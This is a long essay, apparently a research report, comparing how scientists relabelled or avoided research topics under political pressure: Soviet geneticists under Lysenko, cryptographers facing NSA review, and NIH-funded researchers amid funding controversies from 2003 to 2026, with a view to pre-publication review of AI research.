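The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes and minks at a state fur laboratory in Moscow. The authorities had executed his older brother, also a geneticist, in 1937. After the August session, Belyaev spoke out against Lysenko. According to Dugatkin and Trut in *How to Tame a Fox (and Build a Dog)*, he escaped dismissal because the government needed the foreign currency that furs earned. But the laboratory demoted him from department head to senior scientist and halved his pay. He could also no longer teach at the Moscow Fur Institute, and journals rejected his papers immediately.

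In the autumn of 1952 Belyaev travelled to a fur farm at Kohila in Estonia, far from Lysenko's supporters in Moscow. He asked the chief breeder, Nina Sorokina, to mate the calmest foxes with one another each year. He suspected that selection for tameness alone had turned wolves into dogs and produced traits such as floppy ears and patchy coats. This was a question about heredity, so he suggested that Sorokina tell anyone who asked that her team was trying to improve the fur and increase the number of pups. Lysenko considered fox behaviour and physiology acceptable subjects.

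The cover story was partly true. Many domesticated animals breed more than once a year, so Belyaev did hope that tamer foxes would have more pups. Even so, the project is a clear case of relabelling. It also involved secrecy, since he advised Sorokina not to mention the work outside her team.

The geneticist Lyudmila Trut, who co-wrote the book and later headed the experiment, confirms the general pattern in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). She writes that throughout the 1950s Belyaev did genetic research "under the guise of studying animal physiology". Her testimony is valuable but not independent, because she was his student and colleague. She joined the work only at the end of the decade, so the details of the meeting in Estonia are second-hand.

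By then Belyaev could use the word "genetics" again. In 1958 Nikolai Dubinin, director of the new Institute of Cytology and Genetics in Novosibirsk, invited him to set up a department of animal genetics there, according to Science First Hand's *Selection of the Best Friend*. The main experiment began in 1959 with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a farm in Estonia. In September of that year the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who supported Lysenko, visited Novosibirsk and had Dubinin removed, and Belyaev took over as director. By the tenth generation of foxes, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human contact, and by 1999 70–80% did.

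Plant breeders relabelled their work too. At the August session, Pavel Luk'ianenko attributed a successful rust-resistant wheat to Michurin's biology, although he had bred it by genetic methods. Michurin's name carried political weight. Krementsov (1996) argues that in the 1930s Lysenko's followers had benefited from official nationalism by stressing the Russian roots of their ideas, while geneticists stressed their unity with Western colleagues. By crediting Michurin, a breeder could declare his loyalty without changing his methods. After 2003, some American scientists similarly tried to protect themselves by removing sensitive words from their NIH grant applications, though they faced much smaller risks.

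### Radiation research and the physicists

Radiation damages genes, so a country building nuclear weapons had a use for people who understood mutation. Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky was one such Soviet geneticist, and he had worked in Germany before and during the war. In July 1946 a Soviet court sentenced him to ten years in prison for treason. The authorities later moved him to a secret site in the Urals to work on radiation safety, according to Nuremberg Media's *Testimony on Soviet Scientist Timofeev Ressovskys Work in the Reich* (2021).

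The site, known as Laboratory B, was a *sharashka*, a secret research facility run as a prison. It operated from 1946 to 1955 and also employed German scientists. HandWiki's *Laboratory B in Sungul’* (2022) describes two divisions, one for radiochemistry and another, headed by Timofeev-Resovsky, for radiobiophysics. A declassified report in the National Security Archive states that he continued to insist on Mendelian genetics there, but also portrays him as defeatist and uninterested in his work. He was released in 1951.

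He was forcibly reassigned to radiation safety while a prisoner, so he had not relabelled a project of his own and had hardly avoided a topic. His conviction came two years before the August session, so the ban did not cause his change of subject. The ban may have narrowed his choices after his release, when an ordinary university could not have offered him a post in genetics. His reputation abroad rested on his mutation research, for which he was nominated for a Nobel Prize in 1950. When Swedish officials asked whether he was alive, the Soviet authorities did not reply.

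Physicists gave geneticists more general protection only after Stalin's death. In 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter to the party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Three biologists wrote it, but the signatories included the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes such as Yulii Khariton and Mstislav Keldysh. Lysenko then lost the presidency of the agricultural academy, though he remained Khrushchev's personal adviser. In 1956–57 physics institutes within the Academy of Sciences opened genetics laboratories.

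The physicists could take this risk partly because the state depended on them. Borinskaya and colleagues report that officials had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, and that only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it. Geneticists who joined the new laboratories continued to work on genetics and no longer had to disguise it. But this protection came eight years after the ban, too late to help those who needed a job in 1948.

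### Geneticists who lost their posts

Sergei Chetverikov, a founder of Soviet genetics, resigned as head of the department of genetics and breeding at Gorki University, saying that he could not give up genetics and that no other geneticist would believe him if he claimed to. Rapoport lost his party membership for refusing to recant, a penalty that people considered worse than dismissal, and took about ten years to return to science. Both men left under political pressure while still interested in their subject.

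Mikhail Lobashev lost his post at Leningrad State University to Nikolai Turbin. After Stalin's death, the new heads of the biology faculty brought back colleagues whom the university had expelled. Mikhail Navashin began lecturing on genetics there in 1955. Lobashev succeeded him, and in 1963 he published the country's first genetics textbook since the 1948 session. The plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, the bird researcher Aleksandr Promptov and the fungus specialist Konstantin Murashinskii killed themselves. None of the three was primarily a geneticist, which suggests that the persecution spread beyond genetics.

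Other biologists were unemployed for long periods or looked for work in different fields. There were probably many cases of topic avoidance among them, but few had experiments or later careers famous enough to attract a biographer.

The evidence on where geneticists went is therefore biographical, with nothing like Gross's before-and-after comparison of American patents. It can show that particular people relabelled their work, but not how common this was. That would be hard to measure by counting publications, because searches for genetic terms would miss work like Luk'ianenko's. Neighbouring fields would also make a poor comparison group, because in 1950 the authorities held sessions against leading research in physiology, cytology and microbiology as well. The physiology session also suggests that Belyaev's cover was less secure than it might appear.

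### How complete the ban was

Historians disagree about how much genetics survived. Soyfer (2001) writes that the state imposed "a complete ban" on practising and teaching it. According to Spinuzzi's (2017) summary, Nikolai Krementsov's *Stalinist science* (1997) examines how scientists in several disciplines resisted Lysenko's influence while appearing to comply.

Soyfer's description fits university teaching well, since departments closed, their textbooks disappeared, and new students learned Lysenko's biology. It is too strong for research, because Belyaev had a genetic experiment under way in 1952, while Stalin was still alive, and breeders continued to use genetic methods. But work done in secret on a fur farm was a poor substitute for an open discipline with journals, visiting foreign colleagues, and students who could become the next generation of geneticists.

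Official support for Lysenko also varied. In 1951 the party expelled Prezent, Lysenko's chief ideologist, and in 1952 Stalin allowed a botanical journal to publish an article by Turbin, who had taken Lobashev's post, against Lysenko's views on species. Some historians believe the geneticists had nearly won the argument before 1948. But Borinskaya and colleagues think Lysenko was certain to win, because the Cold War made scientists with Western sympathies suspect and the government needed someone to blame for another famine.

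### Recovery after 1964

In October 1964 the Central Committee removed Khrushchev, Lysenko's protector. Genetics returned to the curriculum, and researchers could again work on it openly. Timofeev-Resovsky headed a department of radiobiology and genetics at a medical institute from 1964 to 1969. The usual account ends the affair here, and Gordin, in *Lysenko unemployed*, also dates the official ban to 1948–1965, but he argues against telling the story as a simple rise and fall.

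Personnel changed more slowly than policy. Lysenko's followers kept control of many agricultural colleges and departments and continued to train students. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 session, was president of the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Researchers could now study genes, but those who wanted a career in agricultural science might still depend on people who had helped suppress genetics.

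The history of the ban remained a forbidden subject. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote an account that circulated underground because the authorities would not let him publish it. After an English translation appeared, they confined him to a psychiatric hospital and later expelled him while he was in London. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* reports similar treatment of other chroniclers, including Soyfer, and dates the end of these restrictions to around 1990. Borinskaya and colleagues date it to the mid-1980s, still about twenty years after geneticists regained the right to work.

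## Cryptography and the US National Security Agency, 1977–1994

The American cryptographers who came into conflict with the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1977 risked far less than Soviet geneticists had. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and until the 1970s it had little competition from open research. When university researchers began to publish work on codes, the agency wanted to review their papers before publication, but no law let it require this. In 1981 it settled for voluntary review, and public research on cryptography kept growing.

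### Meyer's letter on export law

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed public-key cryptography, in which anyone may know how to encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method. It works because a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers but, as far as anyone knows, would take impractically long to recover them from the product.

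Rivest was about to present the work at a symposium of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) when one of its members, Joseph Meyer, wrote to warn the institute that publishing on cryptography might break arms export laws. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the IEEE went ahead with the symposium, and faculty advisers presented some of their students' papers so that the universities would provide legal backing. The government took no action. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

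The letter did have a brief chilling effect. Landau recounts in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that Rivest stopped sending out copies of the paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers, then resumed once he and his two coauthors had decided to present it.

The Senate committee found no government harassment of scientists, but it thought the vagueness of the rules discouraged creative work. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised that the arms export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas. They added that requiring pre-publication review might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The opinion stayed unpublished for nearly two years, so researchers had to guess at their legal risk.

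### The secrecy order on Davida's invention

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had invented an encryption device to protect computers from intruders. His university applied for a patent on it through an affiliated foundation in October 1977. Six months later, at the NSA's request, the Patent Office issued a secrecy order of the kind that had sealed thousands of inventions during the Second World War, with the same penalties for disclosure. The Patent Office gave no reason and did not say how long the order would last.

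The Patent Office withdrew the order in June 1978, after the press covered the story and the university's chancellor appealed to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded the research. The applicants never used the formal procedure for challenging it. *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) credits the withdrawal to contacts made by the university's administration. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, gave a different account, though both may be true. He said that middle managers had made a mistake, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. After the publicity brought the case to his attention, he set up a higher-level committee to check such requests, and it found the order unwarranted.

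Inman defended a second secrecy order, on a voice scrambler that a group in Seattle planned to sell. His reviewers had disagreed about it, and he chose secrecy because he believed doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. That order lasted until October. He also pointed out that Davida could have avoided an order by publishing in a journal, since the law covers only patent applications. A cryptographer who feared an order could therefore keep working on the subject by forgoing a patent.

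### Inman's case for restraint

Inman made his case in an interview with *Science* in October 1978, the first that any NSA director had given to the press, and in a speech the following January. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, reproduces much of both. He argued that if American scholars published methods of breaking codes, foreign governments would improve the codes that the NSA was reading. Scholars might also publish principles that the agency already used in its own devices, which would expose American communications. The second risk could last a long time because governments keep code equipment for decades. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War.

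He did not want to stop civilian research. He said any restriction on publishing in the United States should cover only a central core of critical information, under rules as clear as secrecy allowed. He also said the government should carry the burden of proof before a court and compensate anyone who lost money because of a restriction.

At first Inman wanted legal powers like those over nuclear secrets. An internal NSA history called his proposed bill "dead on arrival", according to a *Stanford Magazine* passage that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). By 1980 he was telling Congress that regulation would not work unless researchers agreed to it.

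His claims of harm were hard to check. He told Congress that another committee had seen documented cases in which publication had lost the country vital information, but that he could not describe them in public. He also testified that the government had already examined every idea civilian researchers had produced, and that his staff worried more about where those researchers might be in ten years. The historian David Kahn, who testified with him, had written that most military and diplomatic networks already used ciphers unbreakable in practice. If so, academic papers could do little further harm to the NSA's work against those networks.

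### Adleman's grant

The NSA also tried to influence research through NSF grants. In April 1977 two NSA officials told NSF staff that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over all cryptographic work. The NSF had already looked into this and found no directive that covered research. It agreed to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of grant proposals but kept the funding decisions for itself.

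In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would support his work on number theory and chip design but not his work on cryptography. Inman telephoned the next day and offered NSA money. Adleman said he would not take it, because he feared that the agency might classify his results and cut off his funds if he resisted. Rivest objected that Adleman's research concerned what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question in computer science.

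An applicant in Adleman's position had a reason to drop cryptography or relabel it as number theory. Adleman persisted, and in December the NSF approved his proposal. The award required him to report any result that might need classification and to delay publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed it. MIT objected to these terms and negotiated different wording before Rivest received his own grant in September 1981.

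### How voluntary review worked

In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represented universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. They had no security clearances. In May they voted seven to one to consider a system of prior restraint, provisionally accepting on faith that publication could endanger national security.

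The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it could not judge how much secrecy was needed. Its 1981 report proposed a trial with these steps:

1. The NSA consulted the technical societies and announced which research areas interested it.
2. An author working in one of these areas could send the NSA a manuscript at the same time as submitting it to a journal.
3. The agency returned the manuscript promptly. It could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, or ask the author not to publish at all, and it explained its reasons as far as it felt able.
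4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The committee's opinion did not bind the agency.
5. An author who still disagreed could publish anyway, because neither authors nor journals had to comply.

An earlier draft, less favorable to authors, would have had the committee advise the NSA's director on whether the government should try to restrain publication.

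By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein, and had found security implications in two. It settled both cases with the authors. Landau's 1983 article puts the count at 35, with minor changes to two. *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (Landau) reports that the total had passed 500 by January 1988. By then the NSA no longer gave exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes to a small number of papers. On at least one occasion a researcher withheld work at its request. In *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, the reporter John Markoff (1989) wrote that an NSA spokeswoman had told him the agency approved about 93% of submissions. The remaining 7% may include papers published after changes, so it can't be read as a rate of suppression. None of these figures include papers that authors chose not to submit.

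The NSA disliked that the system let journals receive papers at the same time as the agency did. It feared that a "blockbuster" reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before anyone could object.

### Davida's dissent

Only Davida refused to sign the report, and he wrote a dissent opposing any restraint. He argued, among other things, that nobody could separate basic research in cryptography from its applications. He had told Congress that a programmer with a microprocessor could turn an abstract procedure into a working machine overnight. The dispute over Adleman's grant supports this argument, since the NSA had taken an interest in research that Rivest considered basic theory.

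He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The programme was still voluntary in 1989, but the NSF could attach conditions to a grant, and an employer could forbid a paper that the law allowed, so the choice was not always the author's.

Davida expected that withholding results would harm the quality and direction of research. An NSF advisory panel agreed with him in July 1981, calling the proposed review unnecessary and likely to make researchers less willing to stay at the forefront of the subject. In 1988, Landau found that theoretical computer scientists' early fears of suppression and lost civilian funding had not come true. But Davida told Markoff the next year that the NSA had "bullied the academic community".

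He also argued that weak commercial security endangered the country more than open research did. Landau gives an example from before the dispute, when information from intercepted calls to and from the Department of Agriculture helped the Soviet Union buy record amounts of American grain in 1972–73. In 1989 Davida complained that the United States led the world in cryptographic research but had no products, and he blamed the NSA for opposing a domestic industry. Export controls applied to equipment as well as technical data, and they restrained the use of cryptography far more effectively than the government ever restrained papers about it.

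### The order on Shamir's identification scheme

By 1986 Shamir was at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. With Uriel Feige and Amos Fiat, he had devised a way for people to prove their identity without revealing anything that an eavesdropper could reuse. In a simplified version, everyone knows a number *n*, the product of two secret primes. A cardholder keeps a secret number *s* and publishes *v* = 1/*s*², with all arithmetic done modulo *n*. To prove her identity, she picks a random *r* and sends *r*². The checker then asks for either *r* or *r* × *s*, squares the answer, multiplies it by *v* in the second case, and confirms that the result equals *r*². An impostor who doesn't know *s* can prepare for only one of the two requests, so twenty rounds cut the chance of fooling the checker to less than one in a million.

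The three applied for an American patent in July 1986. Because their application mentioned potential military uses, the Patent Office had to show it to the defence agencies. On 6 January 1987, the office issued a secrecy order at the Army's request. The inventors had to warn every American who knew of the work and report every foreigner to whom they had disclosed it. But they had already described the work at universities on three continents and at two large conferences in California, and had submitted a paper to another conference.

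Shamir wrote to the organisers of that conference for advice, and they alerted colleagues. Scientists at Bell Labs made telephone calls, and a *New York Times* reporter prepared a front-page story. The order was rescinded within two days of calls to the NSA. The official reason was that the inventors were not American. Shamir believed that the NSA had intervened on his behalf and thanked it publicly in his talk in May, but the agency would not comment.

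Less prominent inventors could not count on such help. In the 1979 fiscal year the Patent Office issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these, 200 covered applications that already bore security markings. The other 43 covered applications without such markings, many of them probably from people who did not do classified work.

### Merkle's paper on fast ciphers

By 1989 Merkle was working at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. The government's Data Encryption Standard, then the most widely accepted cipher, suited special hardware and ran slowly in software. Merkle designed two ciphers, Khufu and Khafre, for ordinary processors. Khufu looks up values in large tables computed in advance from the key, which makes it fast on large amounts of data. He reported speeds of 4 to 8 million bits per second on a Sun workstation.

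Xerox showed the paper to government officials while seeking an export licence for a program. Its executives said the NSA had reviewed the paper and preferred that the company not publish it. The agency said it had no record of a review. On 13 July John Gilmore, a computer consultant, posted the full text to an internet discussion system that reached more than 8,000 sites. In his post, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), Gilmore claimed the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. The company denied this and called its decision a business matter.

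Gilmore had received his copy from one of Merkle's reviewers. Gilmore wrote that Merkle would like to see the paper released, but Merkle sent the same sites a letter disagreeing with what Gilmore had done. The ciphers appeared in the open literature the following year.

This attempt at withholding failed because copies were already circulating. If Gilmore's account is right, the NSA used its position as a customer to get what it had no legal power to demand. Under a voluntary system, an employee whose company has government contracts may face more pressure than a professor does.

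### Why public cryptography grew

Review was a small burden for most academic authors. They sent their papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, so review caused no delay if the agency replied promptly. They could also ignore the agency's advice, whereas inventors under wartime secrecy orders had to comply. MIT already sent its cryptographic results to the agency when it sent them to other experts for comment.

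Universities and professional societies gave researchers practical help. The IEEE went ahead with its symposium, MIT negotiated over grant conditions, and Wisconsin's administrators lobbied for Davida. Researchers also had more than one source of money, because the NSF kept funding cryptography and the NSA began its own unclassified grants programme in 1982. If the NSF had handed all cryptography funding to the NSA, as the NSA had hoped, researchers who distrusted the agency might have had to leave the field.

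Meanwhile, businesses needed cryptography. A 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, listed protecting electronic funds transfers, trade secrets and confidential records among its civilian uses. Public-key cryptography had also opened many new questions, and researchers abroad could pursue some of them without being subject to American funding rules. These conditions were all present at once, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

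Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would transfer easily to other sciences. In 1982 only a few dozen researchers worked on cryptography, most of them together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency understood the subject thoroughly and seldom found a problem. In a larger field with less expert reviewers, delays would probably be longer and mistaken objections more common.

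### Evidence of avoided topics

There is little testimony about researchers avoiding topics. Landau wrote in 1988 that some computer scientists felt a chilling effect even from voluntary submission, but she did not name them or describe a project that anyone had dropped. Davida's complaint to Markoff was equally general. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes conflicts over review clauses in research contracts and over the NSA's checks on conference papers, but these again concerned work that researchers had already chosen to do.

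Landau's earlier article gives the nearest thing to a measurement of avoidance. In the first two years after the study group's report, cryptology proposals to the NSF rose by 10%, the same rate as in other areas of theoretical computer science. This is evidence against researchers leaving the field in large numbers. But after a discovery as important as public-key cryptography, cryptology might have been expected to grow faster than those other areas, so equal growth could hide some avoidance. Landau thought two years was too short to tell.

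## NIH-funded research on sex and drugs after the controversy of 2003

Hardly any cryptographers have described dropping a project. A sociologist obtained such accounts from some medical researchers who came under political attack in 2003 by asking them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, was paying for studies of sexual behaviour and drug use, many connected with HIV, when members of Congress questioned whether the work deserved public money. NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, half of the researchers who answered a survey three years later said they had removed sensitive words from their grant applications, and about a quarter said they had gone further.

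This was a political controversy over funding, not pre-publication review. Nobody asked to approve a paper before it appeared.

### The amendment and the list

In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed an amendment to NIH's budget that would have cancelled five grants. Four of them paid for research on sexual behaviour, including studies of undocumented Asian sex workers, the sexuality of ageing men, and the relation between mood and sexual risk-taking. Toomey argued that this work deserved money far less than research on devastating diseases. The House of Representatives rejected the amendment by 212 votes to 210, according to Scientific American's *Do scientists self-censor in politically charged grant applications?*

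At a hearing in October, Republican members of Congress asked NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, to explain the medical benefit of the five grants and five others. The next day a committee staffer sent Zerhouni's office the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. The Republicans apologised and asked NIH to ignore it. Some weeks later the Traditional Values Coalition, a conservative Christian lobbying group, claimed to have written the list. Most of the researchers assumed the group had found them by searching NIH's public grants database for keywords.

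Zerhouni ordered a review of every grant on the list anyway. It found all of them scientifically sound, and in January 2004 he defended the research in a letter to Congress.

### Kempner's interviews and survey

Between October 2005 and June 2006, Kempner interviewed 30 of the researchers by telephone, for about an hour each. They included eight of the ten whose grants members of Congress had singled out. Slides from Kempner's talk *How Do Scientists React to Controversy?* show that 23 were professors of various ranks and seven worked outside universities. She asked open questions about how the controversy had changed their research, then prompted them with questions such as whether it had put them off sex-related work.

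She drew on the answers to write a short online survey, which she sent to all 162 researchers involved. Between June and October 2006, 82 of them (51%) completed it.

| Answer | Share of the 82 respondents |
|---|---|
| Agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect | 71% |
| Agreed that NIH was less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour | 55% |
| Felt nervous, fearful or "paranoid" about the political environment | 54% |
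| Agreed that they personally were less likely to get NIH money | 34% |
| Removed "red flag" words from titles and abstracts | 51% |
| Became more likely to seek money outside NIH | 25% |
| Dropped a study or chose not to renew one | 17% |
| Reframed a study to make it less politically sensitive | 7% |
| Changed job, country or career | 4 people |

Many respondents feared for their field but remained confident about their own grants. According to Kempner, this was because they expected careful wording to protect them. They deleted terms such as "gay", "AIDS", "sex workers" and "needle-exchange", and one described the subjects of a study of sex workers as "women at risk". Most considered these changes cosmetic. Others complained that vague wording made the most innovative grants harder to find in the database.

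The studies that researchers dropped are clear cases of topic avoidance. One team had received reviewers' comments on a proposal about men who have sex with men and needed only to revise and resubmit it, but set it aside. Respondents also reported avoiding research on abortion, emergency contraception, condom use, childhood sexual abuse and the sexual health of adolescents. Reframing is harder to classify because it can change the study itself as well as its description. One researcher, for example, gave up studying single people with minority sexual preferences and studied sexual health in monogamous married couples instead.

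Of the four people who changed careers, two left posts where they had to raise their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay, one moved abroad, and one left academic research. Still, 74 of the 82 researchers had already sent NIH another proposal. Interviewees said that only federal grants could pay for projects as large as the ones they wanted to do.

Kempner writes in the abstract that the controversy strengthened the commitment of about 10% of the group. In the results section, however, 10% is the share who felt "pride" at finding their names on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. It is therefore unclear how many became more committed, but those who did also censored themselves.

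Respondents said that NIH project officers often recommended the changes in wording. A few said the officers sometimes went further and in effect advised them to do a different project. When the study came out in 2008, NIH's acting director, Raynard Kington, told Scientific American, "We have not encouraged them to change their wording." Individual officers may have given informal advice that was never agency policy.

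### How much the survey can show

Some of the researchers checked their files to guard against faulty memory. But Kempner had no comparison group of similar researchers who were not on the list, and she accepts that her study can't show cause and effect. The sample also excludes students, most junior researchers and anyone who had never won an NIH grant, so the 17% figure can't be applied to HIV research as a whole.

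The 80 people who did not complete the survey add more uncertainty. About 42 respondents removed words and about 14 dropped studies. If none of the 80 did either of these things, the shares among all 162 would be 26% and 9%. Three people had refused interviews because they feared someone might subpoena the data, but some of the 80 may have had nothing to report.

Even the lower figures are substantial, given that NIH cancelled no grants.

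### What carries over to pre-publication review

Kempner's percentages are a poor guide to what company researchers would do, because NIH decided whether to fund research, while a company's reviewers decide whether finished work can be published. NIH-funded researchers remained free to publish their results, and those who lost confidence in the agency could apply to a private foundation. An employee whose company blocks a paper has fewer alternatives.

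The order of the responses is more likely to carry over to AI research. Rewording was easy and the most common response, fewer researchers dropped studies, and very few left. AI researchers whose papers are reviewed before publication have the same reasons to try the easiest response first.

Her measurement problem also carries over. Suppose a search of the grants database for "sex workers" finds fewer projects than before. Some researchers may now write "women at risk", and others may have moved on to studying married couples. The search can't distinguish relabelling from abandonment, so doing so requires evidence from outside the grant text, such as interviews or records of whom a study enrolled.

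### Flagged terms since 2025

In 2025 the request to change wording came from NIH itself. President Trump's executive orders of January 2025 targeted programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and what they called gender ideology. *Still funded, no longer counted* (Xie, Zhang and Wang, 2026) quotes NIH guidance of 4 March, taken from court papers, which required staff to review each award before releasing money. If a project did not support DEI activities but its text contained DEI language, staff had to request a version without that language.

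A federal court struck down these directives in June, but in December NIH introduced software that reportedly checks applications for at least 235 terms. *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* describes guidance, obtained by NOTUS, that withholds new funding from grants containing such terms until staff have reviewed them.

Researchers can't easily find out which words to avoid. Jenna Norton, an NIH programme officer, told R&D World (*NIH employees warn of institutionalized destruction one year after Bethesda Declaration*) that officers see only the words flagged in individual grants, never the full list. She said that "African American" had been on the list but was later removed, and that "policy" had been added. Norton is a critic of the system, and GovExec (2026) reports that she was on paid leave after attacking the administration's research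 policies. The White House denied creating a list of banned words and said that agencies were interpreting the president's orders themselves, according to NPR's *Scientists worry about free speech rights under the Trump administration* (2025).

Some of the renegotiated changes are binding. In November 2025, NIH (2025) reminded grant holders that a change in a project's scope becomes a condition of the award. A researcher who agrees to new aims only to satisfy the reviewers may then have to carry them out.

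### Cancelled grants

Grant cancellations need to be treated separately from topic avoidance because the researchers did not choose to drop the topic. NIH terminated roughly 2,200 grants, according to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest*. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. According to the University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding*, NSF told a court that it had taken its search terms from a 2024 Senate report. The terms included words as general as "ally" and "institutional".

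Research on sexual minorities was again a main target. Xie and colleagues examined NIH awards from the 2024 fiscal year that were still active after Trump took office. Of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 46.7% appeared at some point on an independent list of terminations, compared with 4.8% of all awards. By March 2026, the list showed most of these as possibly reinstated.

The gap was still 37.8 percentage points after Xie and colleagues controlled for the number of flagged terms, the NIH institute and the type of award. It was 3.2 points for awards naming Hispanic populations and close to zero for those naming Black populations. They infer that the pressure was on research about sexual minorities, not just on its vocabulary. If so, rewording would have done little to protect the people doing that research.

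### Rewritten grants

Wording also changed in grants that kept their funding. BMJ Group's *Diversity language in US medical research agency grants declined 25% since 2024* summarises a study of 17,701 NIH grants awarded between January 2024 and June 2025. Diversity-related words fell from 11.11 to 5.42 per thousand between October and November 2024, before the new administration took office. Applicants normally write their abstracts months before an award, so a sudden change in what they proposed is unlikely to explain the fall. Later editing may account for part of it, because Xie and colleagues found that NIH summaries had often changed after the award date.

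The same study compared 1,967 grants with their earlier versions. Diversity-related words disappeared from the 2025 abstracts at ten times the rate of other words. Because the comparison was between versions of the same grants, a change in which projects NIH funded cannot explain the difference.

Xie and colleagues did the same on a larger scale, following 37,790 continuing awards from the 2024 fiscal year to 2025. Of the 5,461 abstracts that contained a flagged term and had a later version, 39.7% lost every such term within a year. The year before, only 4 of 5,242 had done so. The editors paid attention to meaning and rarely changed phrases such as "a minority of cells".

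Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had stopped naming a racial or ethnic population, to see whether more than the wording had changed. In 49, the edit had recast an aim or another part of the study concerning that population. In 20, it had changed only the wording, and one summary was completely rewritten. The judgements were difficult, and the reviewers agreed only moderately before a third person settled their differences.

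The description of a project's aims can change without the experiments changing, so the researchers also checked clinical trial registrations, which the NIH review did not govern. They looked at projects that had named any of the populations affected by the new policies.

| Linked clinical trials, January 2025 to September 2026 | Summary dropped the population | Summary unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Active trials that stopped early or were suspended | 8 of 179 (4.5%) | 13 of 529 (2.5%) |
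| Trials that removed the population from their eligibility criteria | 7 of 45 (15.6%) | 5 of 105 (4.8%) |

Both differences could be due to chance. New trials naming the population were about equally common in the two groups. So far the trials appear to have changed less than the summaries, but the numbers are small and the period is short.

It is also unclear who made the edits. NIH officials required some, and researchers may have made others on their own initiative. Economists' working papers are better evidence of voluntary changes, because no federal agency had to approve them. Rohner and colleagues, who found a fall in flagged words when they compared American universities, also had a language model classify each abstract's subject without using the list of flagged words. At the universities most dependent on federal money, flagged environmental terms became less common relative to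 other universities (*p* = 0.061), but the share of papers on environmental subjects barely changed. This suggests relabelling rather than a change of subject, although the estimates are imprecise. The same test can't distinguish between the two for gender and race, because 85% of papers on those subjects had used a flagged word.

Climate researchers openly describe relabelling their work. The news site Grist counted NSF grants that mentioned "climate change" in their titles or abstracts and found 889 in 2023 and 148 in 2025. That is a fall of 83%, though *At the National Science Foundation, 'climate change' is disappearing from proposals* (2026), GovExec's republication of the article, gives 77%. NSF had approved fewer climate grants, but the phrase "extreme weather" had also become more common. Trent Ford, the state climatologist of Illinois, now writes "weather extremes" in his proposals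 and says that grants obviously about climate change get through if they avoid the phrase "climate change". Austin Becker, who studies ports, switched to "coastal resilience" during Trump's first term and never switched back.

### Effects on official statistics

Kempner's measurement problem now affects the government's figures. NIH uses software to sort grants into spending categories based on their text. Among projects in the minority health research category that continued to receive funding, 99.4% of those with unchanged summaries stayed in the category, compared with only 15.7% of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic population.

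NIH's published spending on the category fell from $2,612 million in 2024 to $1,944 million in 2025. In the narrower set of grants that Xie and colleagues could follow, the net fall was $553.7 million. Projects that kept their funding but lost both the population's name and the category had accounted for $125 million in 2024, and awards recorded as terminated had accounted for $71.7 million. Some of the apparent decline in minority health research therefore came from edited summaries, which the published totals don't show. Most of the edits have lasted. In records for the 2026 fiscal year available by the end of September, only 3 of 200 projects that had dropped a population's name were using it again.

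## Research on dangerous pathogens since 2001

Research on deadly pathogens is the closest precedent for dangerous-capability research in AI, because an accident or a detailed paper could help start an epidemic. By contrast, the politicians who attacked NIH grants in 2003 thought the research was a waste of money but did not claim that its results were dangerous. Since 2001 US authorities have restricted who may hold the most dangerous organisms, asked two journals to leave out details, suspended funding twice and banned federal money for some experiments. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after the first of these measures but became much more expensive. There is less evidence that researchers avoided topics, except that one group of biologists publicly gave up a goal and wants others to do the same.

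### The rules on listed agents

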